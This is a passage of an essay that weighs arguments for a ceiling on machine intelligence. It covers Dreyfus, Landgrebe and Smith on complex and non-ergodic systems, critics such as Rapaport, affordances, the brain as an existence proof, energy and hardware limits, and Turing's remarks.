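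Dreyfus did much better than his opponents on common sense. In the 1980s companies built "expert systems" out of rules collected from specialists. These systems worked in narrow fields but failed on cases any sensible person would have handled. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. His team entered millions of facts and rules over several decades without producing a machine with the common sense of a child. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also came to distrust detailed internal descriptions of the world, and built robots that responded more directly to their sensors.

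The textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whom Fjelland quotes, suggested that a more accurate title for Dreyfus's book would have said it was about what logical, rule-based systems can't do if they don't learn. On this reading, Dreyfus found a limit of one method of building AI. Language models now handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's, although they have no bodies and nobody gave them a rule about playpens. They learned from text written by people who do have bodies, a source of common sense that Dreyfus did not foresee.

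His point about the body also suggests what engineers should build, because if intelligence needs a body, a robot could have something that a computer in a box lacks. To establish a ceiling for robots, one would need to show that no manufactured body is good enough. In 2007 Dreyfus wrote that a successful program would need at least a model of a body very like ours, with its needs and pleasures, and he thought the chances of this were extremely poor. He knew the field well, but he was judging how difficult the task was and did not offer a proof.

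### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

In the foreword to their book, Landgrebe and Smith write that friendly audiences usually accuse them of repeating the mistake of earlier sceptics. They reply that Dreyfus was right, but that he relied on Heidegger's philosophy while they rely on the mathematics of complex systems. The difference matters because they want their conclusion to cover neural networks and any future software.

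The foreword argues that an AGI is impossible. To build one, engineers would have to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. But the human neurocognitive system is a complex system, and according to the foreword, nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

"Complex" is a technical term here. A locomotive has many parts, but engineers can describe what it does with equations that are accurate almost to the limits of measurement. Landgrebe and Smith call this a logic system. A complex system, such as the weather, a language or a group of children in a playground, behaves differently. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, give three marks of one:

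- Its phase space varies. The phase space is the set of variables that one needs to describe the system, and a complex system gains and loses variables, as when a child learns to swim or to play tag.
- It is non-ergodic, which means roughly that its past is a poor sample of its future.
- It depends on context, so that its parts interact differently in different surroundings.

In that paper, they argue that engineers cannot match even the intelligence of bees and other arthropods, and therefore cannot match mammalian or human intelligence either.

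The 2026 paper rests mainly on ergodicity. Take a quantity X that changes over time, such as the height of one water molecule in a still, sealed bottle. We can average X in two ways. We can follow one molecule for a very long time, or we can average over all the possible cases at a single moment. The process is ergodic for X if the two averages agree:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows.

The left side is the average over time along a single run, and E[X] is the average over all possible runs. If they agree, watching one run for long enough gives the average over all runs. If the time average depends on how the run began or what happened along the way, or if it never settles down, the process is non-ergodic. A human life seems to be like this, and nobody can repeat their childhood to check what they learned from it.

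Landgrebe and Smith then connect this to machine learning. Suppose that engineers train a network f on n examples, each of which pairs an input xᵢ with the right output yᵢ. Training reduces the average error on these examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how wrong an output is. What the engineers want is a small error on cases that the network will meet later. The error in training is a good guide to this only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are both complex and non-ergodic, so later cases will always include some that the training distribution did not cover. They conclude that nobody can sample human intelligence adequately, and that learning from data cannot produce the model that an AGI would need.

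### The gamble

They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, the player flips a fair coin, and her wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if she wins or by 0.6 if she loses. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so she loses about 5% each time.

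After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,150 on average, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average. Someone who looked only at the average would recommend the game, and nearly everyone who took this advice and kept playing would go broke.

A very simple program can do well in the same game. It stakes a quarter of its wealth in each round and keeps the rest. A win multiplies its wealth by 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.125, and a loss multiplies it by 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. Its typical growth factor is √(1.125 × 0.9), or about 1.006, so it gains about 0.6% a round.

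| Stake in each round | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round | $100 after 50 wins and 50 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +5% | −5.1% | $0.52 |
| A quarter | +1.25% | +0.6% | $186 |

The program's wealth is still non-ergodic, since its average growth differs from its typical growth. The program can't predict a single toss, and all it needs to know about the coin is the odds. The best stake in this game is a quarter of its wealth, which a machine could find by trying different fractions on past tosses. So a machine that learns from the past can act well in some non-ergodic processes.

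Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, and that one cannot conclude from it that non-ergodic phenomena are regular, in the sense of having patterns that recur. This caution is reasonable, because the program depends on the game's odds and multipliers never changing. But if the program can handle the gamble because the rules stay fixed, then the obstacle would have to be changing rules, not non-ergodicity alone.

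A process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to predict. For example, a machine might toss a coin once, when it is switched on, then print 1 forever if the coin lands heads and 0 forever if it lands tails. The average over time is either 1 or 0, but the average over all runs is ½, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition. A learner that had seen only one run might expect the same digit in every run, but after a few runs it would learn to repeat whatever came first. Training data from a non-ergodic process can therefore represent future cases well, provided they include enough runs.

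Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger premise that the world keeps producing situations for which no amount of past data prepares a machine. They might defend it with the varying phase space from their 2021 paper, but then their argument would no longer rest on the theorems about ergodicity.

### New situations

Almost any paragraph that a person types into a language model is a sequence of words that nobody has written before, and the model usually gives a sensible answer. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on any sequence of tokens that their training material does not contain is therefore false if taken literally. They presumably mean sequences that differ from the training material in some deeper way, but then they have to say how different, and whether people cope with that much novelty themselves.

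In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith described a self-driving car in the dense traffic of downtown San Francisco or on the mountain passes around Lake Tahoe. A flock of birds flies low over the road just as a child runs out after a ball, or a confused pedestrian stumbles across in thick fog. Landgrebe and Smith say such events can add dimensions to the phase space that were not in the training data.

Whether this defeats the car depends on how it represents what it sees. If it needs a separate variable for each kind of event, it will run out of variables. But if it registers that something solid is moving into its path, it can represent birds, balls and pedestrians with the variables it already has, and brake. A human driver who has never seen this combination of birds, ball and child brakes too. Waymo, Google's sister company, has carried paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco since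 2023. Remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, and the cars are still far from being able to drive anywhere on Earth. But they do drive in San Francisco, despite the difficulty of sampling every possible street scene.

Landgrebe and Smith also called a conversation agent with the spontaneity of a human being "unreachable". They observed that chatbots still could not even book a flight smoothly, more than fifty years after the first ones. *In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to a symposium on their book, notes that the book came out only a few months before ChatGPT. Machines have since become far better at conversation through more training on the kind of data that Landgrebe and Smith considered inadequate. Their reply to the symposium, *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, says that language models do not understand their prompts and "do not know anything". That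 may be true, but like Searle's argument it concerns understanding, whereas the 2021 claim was about what machines would be able to do.

### Forecasting and acting

Another part of the argument is about errors that grow, which is the starting point of *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, a paper that evaluates Landgrebe and Smith's case. Nobody can solve the equations for many natural systems exactly, so we have to approximate, and in these systems small differences at the start lead to large differences at the end. Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that even an approximation of a complex system must fail, because its results will deviate exponentially from reality.

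This is a serious problem for long forecasts, but less so for an agent that can look again. If someone lets go of a metre-long stick, hinged at its base, when it is a tenth of a degree off vertical, the tilt reaches a full degree in less than a second and the stick soon hits the floor. No one could keep it up by calculating its whole future at the start, because any error in the first measurement would grow in the same way. But a cheap motor with a sensor can balance it indefinitely by measuring and correcting the tilt many times a second, because its model only has to be good enough to last until the next measurement.

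Landgrebe and Smith could correctly answer that a stick on a hinge is a logic system with known equations, which again shows how much depends on whether the rules of a situation change. Exponential growth of errors, like non-ergodicity, doesn't prevent a machine from acting well.

### People face the same world

Rapaport makes the most natural objection, that people live in this complex world too. We have seen only a small part of it and cannot write down equations for it, yet we manage fairly well. He points out that Landgrebe and Smith ask more of machines than of us. For self-driving cars, they demand "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which no human driver offers. Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

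He adds that a perfect model might be a handicap. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith wrote in 1985 that every model has to ignore things, because an agent that took everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act. Animals' senses also discard most of what reaches them. The researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. If he is right, anything intelligent normally has incomplete knowledge of a changing world, so this alone cannot rule out intelligent machines.

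In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith conceded that people fail in conversations too, but said that machines fail in a different way that shows they cannot meet basic human expectations at all. This is a fair point about the kind of error. A person who misses a joke makes a different kind of mistake from a program that answers a cry for help with a routine question, an example from their book. But their claim is also a prediction about what machines will do, so people can check it by talking to them, and the machines of 2021 are a poor guide to later ones.

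In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith go further. They say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. On this view, people succeed without a mathematical model of the world.

This weakens the rest of the argument, because if a brain can respond well to a complex world without a mathematical model of it, then responding well does not require such a model. Landgrebe and Smith would say that it does for computers, because everything a computer does is the execution of some mathematical function. A trained network is a mathematical function, but it maps inputs to actions, and it may produce suitable actions without describing the whole world or the whole brain, just as the program in the gamble does well without describing the coin's flight. Landgrebe and Smith have not ruled out that such a function could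 be good enough.

People probably also need preparation to respond to new situations. Children spend years learning to walk, talk and judge what others want, and Dreyfus counted the lack of a childhood among the things that hold computers back. An adult copes with a strange situation by drawing on decades of experience with other situations. A machine that had practised in many homes before it entered a new one would be prepared in much the same sense.

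### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith's premise that engineers must emulate the human neurocognitive system does not depend on ergodicity, and Rapaport rejects it. He distinguishes simulation, which requires only the same output for the same input, from emulation, which also requires working in the same way. If one program alphabetizes a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighbours and another does it by splitting the list and merging the sorted halves, they simulate but do not emulate each other. Most AI researchers, he says, want machines to have the abilities and do not mind whether they get them as a person does. In this sense, Deep Blue simulated a chess master's results without emulating a chess master.

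He compares the argument to a claim that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough. Even if no ladder could reach the moon, people might still go by rocket. Dreyfus had made a similar comparison against the optimists, joking that the first person to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. The two comparisons are compatible, because progress or failure with one method may be weak evidence of whether the final goal can be reached.

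Landgrebe and Smith respond to the suggestion that a machine could reach its goals in its own way. They consider Hutter's definition of intelligence, which in its mathematical form describes an agent collecting rewards across many environments. They object that training such an agent would require representative sequences of rewards, which no process can supply for an open environment. They add that existing agents of this type do not adapt the way ants and termites do when colonising a house.

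So their position does not depend entirely on copying brains, because even a machine that worked nothing like a brain would have to deal with a complex world. But this argument relies on the claim about data, which has the gap described above. The comparison with ants is an observation about the machines of 2021. It supports a limit on present methods, and a better robot could refute it.

They also consider engineers who build things by trial and error, without a theory. They reply that if a device works, a mathematical model of how it works always exists, or someone could build one. They say this is obvious for neural networks, because a network is itself an algorithm. This seems correct, but it counts against their argument, because it means that nobody needs the model beforehand. Engineers could train a network by trial and error, find that it works in kitchens and conversations, and so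 discover that an adequate model existed after all. The fact that nobody knows how to write one down today doesn't rule this out.

Rapaport raises another doubt about the mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith take their theory of complex systems mainly from a textbook by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, who reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible by nature and call them "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as concluding that the necessary mathematics would never come. Rapaport treats this as an appeal to authority, and a pessimistic opinion from two great physicists is weaker evidence than the proofs of Gödel and Turing.

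Fjelland is more sympathetic. He agrees that AGI is impossible and thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown Dreyfus to be basically right. He likes their example of a pause in conversation, where the right length depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and on whether the other person has just looked at a phone. He adds that a computer is not in the world and so cannot tell an object from a representation of it, and he concludes that chatbots will always be unreliable.

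Robots make that last claim harder to defend. A robot can reach for a cup, find that the cup is only a picture, and correct its mistake. Fjelland would have to explain why this does not count as being in the world, and it would not be enough to point out that chatbots cannot do it.

Fjelland disagrees with Landgrebe and Smith, whose subtitle is "Artificial Intelligence without Fear", about what would follow from a ceiling. He replies that machines without general intelligence can still change us for the worse, by flooding public life with propaganda or by letting our skills decay. A ceiling on machine intelligence would not limit how much people depend on machines. He describes a passenger ship whose satellite navigation failed on the way from Bermuda to Boston. The system was nowhere near human intelligence, but the crew trusted it for more than thirty hours while they drifted off course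 and ended up on a sandbank.

### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a related argument from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what a thing offers a particular creature. For example, a chair is a seat for a person but not for a fish. Affordances also depend on the creature's goal. A person can use a screwdriver to turn a screw, lever open a tin of paint or wedge a door.

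Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that no one can list all of an object's uses in advance. The uses have no natural order, and the next cannot be deduced from those already known, because it may depend on an object or a purpose that does not exist yet. They say an algorithm works only within possibilities that its programmer has fixed, so it cannot find and exploit new affordances as organisms do. They conclude that AI research will not reach true AGI as long as it stays algorithmic.

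The claim about lists is plausible, but we should ask whether people meet the same standard, as Rapaport asked of Landgrebe and Smith. Nobody has a complete list of a screwdriver's uses in their head. Someone who needs to pry off a lid looks for something long, thin and stiff, and tries it. A program could in principle search the same way, and so find a new use when it needs one, even if it can't list every use beforehand. Chess programs can already find strong moves in positions that nobody has listed.

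Programs have found uses for objects that their programmers did not expect. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained software agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use the ramps to climb over the walls. When the hiders began to lock the ramps in place away from their shelters, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers had not known that their simulation allowed this.

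Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman have a good reply to that example. Unlike the physical world, the simulation had programmers who determined what was possible in it. Its laws were fixed, so every trick the agents found was already among the possibilities its programmers had created, whether they realised it or not.

In an older experiment, published in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex worked with physical circuits. They used an evolutionary program, which makes random changes and keeps the best results, to rewire a board of transistors. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, but one of the circuits used the tracks on the board as an aerial and picked up the signal from a nearby computer. The program found this affordance by trying changes and measuring the results, although nobody had listed "radio receiver" among the possible uses of the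 parts and the program contained no concept of a radio.

A defender can point out that Bird and Layzell chose the goal. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman emphasize this point, arguing that an organism has its own goals because it has to keep itself alive, while a machine's goals come from its designers. This may be an important difference between organisms and present machines, but it is a separate argument from the one about lists. A plumber also gets her goal from someone else, and she still needs intelligence to reach it when she doesn't have the right tool. If a robot could improvise as well as she does, its lack of its own goals would not show that it had reached a ceiling on what it can do.

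## Does the human brain show that there is no ceiling?

The most common argument against a ceiling is that brains are physical and intelligent, so a physical system can be intelligent. This is an existence proof, an actual case that shows a thing is possible, just as birds show that something heavier than air can fly.

Winikoff (2017), a computer scientist who thinks fears of superintelligent machines are misplaced, accepts that we know human-level intelligence is possible. Most people who believe there is a ceiling also accept the premises. Searle says that brains are machines, Penrose looks for the source of mathematical insight in physics, and Landgrebe and Smith call their view a version of strict materialism. Someone who thinks, as Descartes did, that the mind is partly non-physical can reject the argument at the start, but few people in this debate do.

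However, the argument is about physical systems in general. Brains are living tissue that grows from an embryo, while the machines in question are mostly digital computers. Extending the argument from brains to computers requires a further premise about what computers can do.

### From brains to computers

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) gives one version of the argument. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. We will be able to emulate it, that is, simulate its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. If we do, the result will be artificial intelligence. He supports the second step by claiming that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes as closely as we like.

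That claim is close to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Church and Turing originally proposed that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any physical system that finite means can realise. He showed that a classical Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, and described a universal quantum computer that can.

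In quantum mechanics, the state ψ of a closed system changes over time according to

ψ(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0),

where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies of the parts and how they interact. Given H and the starting state ψ(0), every later state follows by calculation. If the brain is a physical system like any other, a quantum computer could in principle do this calculation for a brain.

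An ordinary computer could also simulate the brain to any chosen accuracy, but perhaps not in any realistic time. Writing down the state of n particles, each with two possible settings, can take 2ⁿ numbers, and for 300 particles that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So the principle gives little reason to expect a practical simulation on an ordinary computer unless a much coarser description of the brain is enough, such as one that follows the signals between neurons and ignores individual atoms. Neuroscientists mostly work at that level, though nobody knows exactly how much detail a simulation could leave out.

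Some people rely instead on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems don't establish whether training will ever find the right network. They are right, so the theorems cannot show that anyone will build an intelligent machine. They also object that the world is not confined to a bounded range. But a robot receives its inputs through sensors, and a camera with a million pixels can produce only a finite number of different images, however open the world is.

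### Three objections to the principle

Landgrebe and Smith point out that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is an unproven conjecture about physics, and that modern physics' models of nature are very incomplete. These are good reasons not to treat the principle as certain, but they aren't evidence that it is false. A relevant counterexample would be a brain process that thinking depends on and that no computer can approximate. Penrose has proposed one, but nobody has shown that it exists.

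Even if such a process exists, the ceiling would apply only to digital computers. As Chalmers notes, an artificial intelligence need not be a computer in the usual sense, so the existence proof would still hold for machines in general.

Their next objection is about data. Using the equation above for a brain would require H, the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith say we have no such models and no way to measure the starting state. This seems right, and it probably rules out copying a particular person's brain particle by particle.

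But intelligence can't depend on details that fine. No two people's brains have the same arrangement of atoms, and a cup of coffee changes a brain far more than the precision of this copy would allow, yet the person can still think. Engineers would only have to reach one of the enormous number of states that produce intelligence.

Even a coarse copy is hard to make. Biologists mapped the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. They still cannot reproduce everything the worm does, partly because a wiring diagram does not show how strong the connections are. In 2024 they mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 85 billion. So Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that nobody will copy a human brain for a very long time, but, as Rapaport argued against them, an intelligent machine need not be a copy.

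Landgrebe and Smith's last objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only a single path of a non-ergodic system. But the original brain can't predict an open environment either. Suppose engineers ran an exact simulation of a plumber's brain, connected it to a robot's cameras and let it control the robot's hands. Its thoughts would soon differ from hers, but it should cope with an unfamiliar kitchen about as well as she does. Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains cope with open environments, and an exact simulation would have the same ability.

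### What the existence proof leaves open

The human brain shows that matter can reach human-level intelligence, but not that people can find a design that works. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence* (2019), the roboticist Winfield compares computing power to marble. A cathedral might take 150,000 tons of it, but the marble is useless without a design and the skills and tools to carry it out.

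Evolution produced brains without design or understanding, which shows that a blind search can succeed, but not that success is likely. Only creatures on a planet where the search succeeded can ask how likely success was, so our existence doesn't tell us how many planets had life for billions of years and never produced anything clever. The search on Earth also took more than three billion years.

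The brain also does not show that anything more intelligent than a person is possible. Winikoff stresses that we have an example of human-level intelligence but none of superintelligence.

### Ceilings above human level

Winikoff compares a self-improving machine to a skydiver, who stops accelerating once air resistance brings her to terminal velocity. Intelligence might level off too, since nothing travels faster than light and some problems have no efficient solution. The comparison is fair, but terminal velocity depends on the density of the air. In 2012 Felix Baumgartner jumped from a balloon 39 kilometres up, where the air is very thin, and fell faster than sound. Similarly, we would need to know what limits intelligence, and how strongly, before we could say where it levels off.

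The AI researcher Walsh (2016) makes a more detailed case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that it will then improve itself at a runaway pace. Physical laws limit any thinking machine, and he suggests that further limits may emerge from the complexity of intelligence itself. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. The estimate comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, so if anything it suggests a limit that rises with brain size.

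Walsh also argues from diminishing returns. Suppose a machine starts at level 1 on some scale of intelligence and its first redesign adds ½. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, its level is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …,

which never passes 2, even after infinitely many redesigns. The mathematics is right, but returns can diminish without producing a ceiling. If the gains are ½, ⅓, ¼, ⅕ and so on, each is smaller than the last, yet the total eventually passes any level you choose. It does so very slowly, taking more than 12,000 redesigns to reach 10. To get a ceiling from diminishing returns, we would have to know how fast they diminish, and nobody has measured that for machines that redesign themselves.

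Chalmers defends the opposite view. He argues that, unless something prevented it, AI would lead to "AI+", a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and then to "AI++", a machine at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He calls the things that might prevent this "defeaters". They include disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, and deliberate prevention. A nuclear war could stop the process at any point, but it would not show that intelligence has a limit. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources is harder to classify, because it could mean either that people were unlucky or that they never had the ability.

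Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but thinks it unlikely that human processing is anywhere near them. Signal speeds give this some support, since our nerves carry signals at about 100 metres a second at best, and signals in a wire travel more than a million times faster. The AI researcher Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, claims that humans have already reached the physical limit of intelligence, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and her gut could not supply larger ones. If he is right, this is a limit on mammals, because a computer does not develop in a womb and can draw as much power as its owner will pay for.

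Go, a board game that people have played for more than two thousand years, offers a narrow test of whether humans are near the ceiling. If the best players had been close to perfect play, no program could have beaten them by much. In 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. So human players had been a long way from the ceiling in Go without knowing it. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this result may not carry over to running a company or raising a child. Walsh concludes that we have no reason to suppose that the limit is close to human intelligence, and little reason to suppose that it is far above.

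### The energy cost of thinking

Physics does limit how much computing a machine can do with a given amount of energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information costs at least

k_B T ln 2,

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It is a limit in principle, although it applies only to operations that erase information.

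The average person uses around 9,000 kilojoules a day, or roughly 100 watts, and the brain uses about a fifth of that, or 20 watts. At Landauer's minimum energy per bit, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) puts the brain's actual computing power between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ bits a second. If so, the brain uses between about 700 and 7 million times the minimum energy.

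The range is wide because it isn't clear what counts as a bit in a brain, but other physicists also think that the brain is far from the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel mentions cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. By contrast, the forum post *Brain Efficiency* calculates that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the limit for sending signals. But this assumes the brain's existing layout, and a different layout might need less wire.

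Present computers are much further from Landauer's limit. A typical AI chip of the early 2020s draws about 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second, so each operation uses more than 200 million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Each operation involves thousands of bits, so the energy used per bit is still tens of thousands of times the minimum. Engineers could probably close only part of this gap, because a transistor that runs too close to the minimum makes mistakes. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a graphics chip from 2021 used about a hundred times the least power that would keep it fairly reliable.

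A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, roughly what an American home uses in four months. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each drawing a kilowatt, uses that much in about two minutes. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* concludes from facts like these that we should not argue for the feasibility of AI from "substrate independence", the idea that the same mind could run on any suitable material. The warning is fair, because a theoretically possible machine might need too much power to be worth running. But these energy figures cannot establish a limit in principle at human level, because the brain shows that 20 watts is enough for the right design.

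### Winfield's estimate

Winfield asked how much energy it would take to produce human-equivalent AI by artificial evolution, in which a computer simulates creatures, tests them and breeds from the best. This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand how intelligence works. The energy needed is

E = g × p × e,

where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population, and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature.

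He starts from a simulated robot with a neural network about the size of the roundworm's, which uses about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times as much as a very small living organism. A network as complex as a human brain might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times more, and cleverer creatures take longer to test, so he sets e at 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). He then multiplies by a million to cover the generations, the populations, the other species that must evolve alongside, and the failed runs, which gives 100,000 exajoules. Humanity used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so the project would take all the energy we produce for about 200 years.

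Winfield calls the factor of a million very optimistic, so the true energy requirement could be much higher. It could also be much lower, because e depends on the hardware, and chips a hundred times more efficient would cut 200 years to two. The estimate describes a practical limit on one method, and Winfield lists two other methods, designing an intelligence and reverse-engineering one. He concludes only that energy requirements "are likely to limit progress".

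He also conjectures that simulating a complex system always takes more energy than the system itself uses. For example, he says Lee Sedol burned about 170 Calories in a two-hour game, and AlphaGo used about 50,000 times more. AlphaGo would then have drawn about 5 megawatts, which seems far too high for the 48 specialised chips that its makers later said it ran on. AlphaGo Zero needed only four. AlphaGo was also not simulating Lee, and Winfield's conjecture does not apply to machines that do a job in their own way. A pocket calculator, for instance, multiplies with much less energy than a person does because it doesn't have to imitate the person.

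### Dettmers on hardware

Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks hardware will limit AI much sooner. He argues that each equal step of progress needs several times the resources of the one before. Until recently this was affordable because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, kept getting better for the same money.

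Suppose each step takes ten times as much computing as the last. If chips also become ten times cheaper between steps, every step might cost $100 million. If chips stop getting cheaper after the first step, the second costs $1 billion and the fifth costs $1 trillion.

According to Dettmers, GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Later gains came from improvements that engineers can make only once, such as replacing 16-bit numbers with 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. The underlying problem is moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but the data still has to travel from memory to the place where the chip does the arithmetic, and that cost falls much more slowly. In December 2025 he gave scaling one or perhaps two more years. (He later revealed that an AI model had written more than 95% of the essay, working from his spoken remarks.)

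Dan Fu, a researcher at Together AI, which sells computing for AI, published a reply a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that the best training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' capacity, and that finished models often use less than 10% when they run. Going from 20% to 100% would let the same chips do five times as much training, which is less than one of the tenfold steps in the example. Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Those in use at the time had trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones had yet to make a difference.

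Such a cluster has since produced a model, OpenAI's Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports Huang's statement that Astra trained on 100,000 of his company's Grace Blackwell chips and has achieved AGI. Huang has an obvious interest in saying so. Astra fits what Fu said about hardware, but it doesn't prove Dettmers wrong. Dettmers's definition of AGI includes physical work, which Astra cannot do without a body, and Astra arrived within the year or two that he had allowed.

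Even if Dettmers is right about GPUs, "never" does not follow. In his January debate with Fu on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he blamed the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay caused by keeping a computer's memory and processor apart. Brains don't separate them in this way, and other machines need not either. A reader of his essay complained that it ignored memristors, electronic components that can store a value and compute with it in the same place. Memristors may never work well enough to replace GPUs, but Dettmers would have to rule out every such alternative to show that the limit applies to all machines and not just to present chips.

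In a comment under the post *Brain Efficiency*, its author says that about 1,000 GPUs would already be enough to run about 1,000 brain-sized minds if we knew the brain's remaining secrets. On that view, the bottleneck is that we don't know the right algorithms, and we can't predict how long it will take to find them from the limits of physics or the price of chips.

Dettmers expects robots to do even worse than language models, because they learn in the same expensive way and somebody has to collect their data in the physical world. He adds that many of the tasks robots still cannot do, such as sewing sleeves onto a T-shirt, are not worth much money. Both obstacles are economic, and they might keep robots out of our homes for decades, but data would become cheaper if working robots collected it while they worked.

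## How much can be settled by argument alone?

Most ceiling arguments, Dettmers's case about chips included, fit a single form with three premises:

1. The limit: no machine of class C can do X.
2. The membership premise: every machine that anyone could build belongs to C.
3. The human premise: people can do X.

If all three premises are true, no machine will ever match people at X. Someone may be able to prove the limit by argument alone, because it can be a theorem. The other two premises concern what engineers can build and what people can do, and testing them usually requires observation.

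To establish a limit on machine intelligence, each of these arguments needs a further premise that is not a theorem. Lucas uses Gödel's theorem, but he also assumes people know that a formal system as large as a human mind is consistent. Penrose assumes that mathematicians' considered beliefs are sound. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst case in their proof. Dreyfus described programs made of explicit rules, and engineers later built a different kind. Landgrebe and Smith assume that the world keeps producing situations that people can cope with but no data can prepare a machine for. The bound on transformers covers one pass through the network, but a model that writes out its working makes many passes.

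It is also hard to choose a class that makes all three premises true together. If C is narrow, such as programs made of hand-written rules, the limit may be easy to prove, but engineers can build something outside C. If C is as wide as "all physical systems", nobody can build anything outside it, but it includes people, so the limit applies to us too. A successful argument needs a class that contains everything engineers could ever build and leaves out the brain. Penrose proposes the class of systems whose behaviour a Turing machine can compute, but whether the brain lies outside that class is a question for physics and neuroscience.

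### Turing on what machines will never do

Many people claim that machine intelligence has a ceiling without identifying anything that would impose one. In his 1950 paper, Turing collected claims that no machine will ever do certain things, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. He remarked that people usually offer no support for such claims, and guessed that they reach them by induction. In his view, people have seen thousands of machines that are ugly, do one narrow job, and are useless for anything slightly different, so they conclude that all machines must be like that.

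Induction is a good way to learn about the world if the sample is fair. Turing compared people who judged all machines by the ones they had seen to English children, who might decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The machines most people knew in 1950 had little or no memory, and he thought this explained many of the supposed disabilities of machines.

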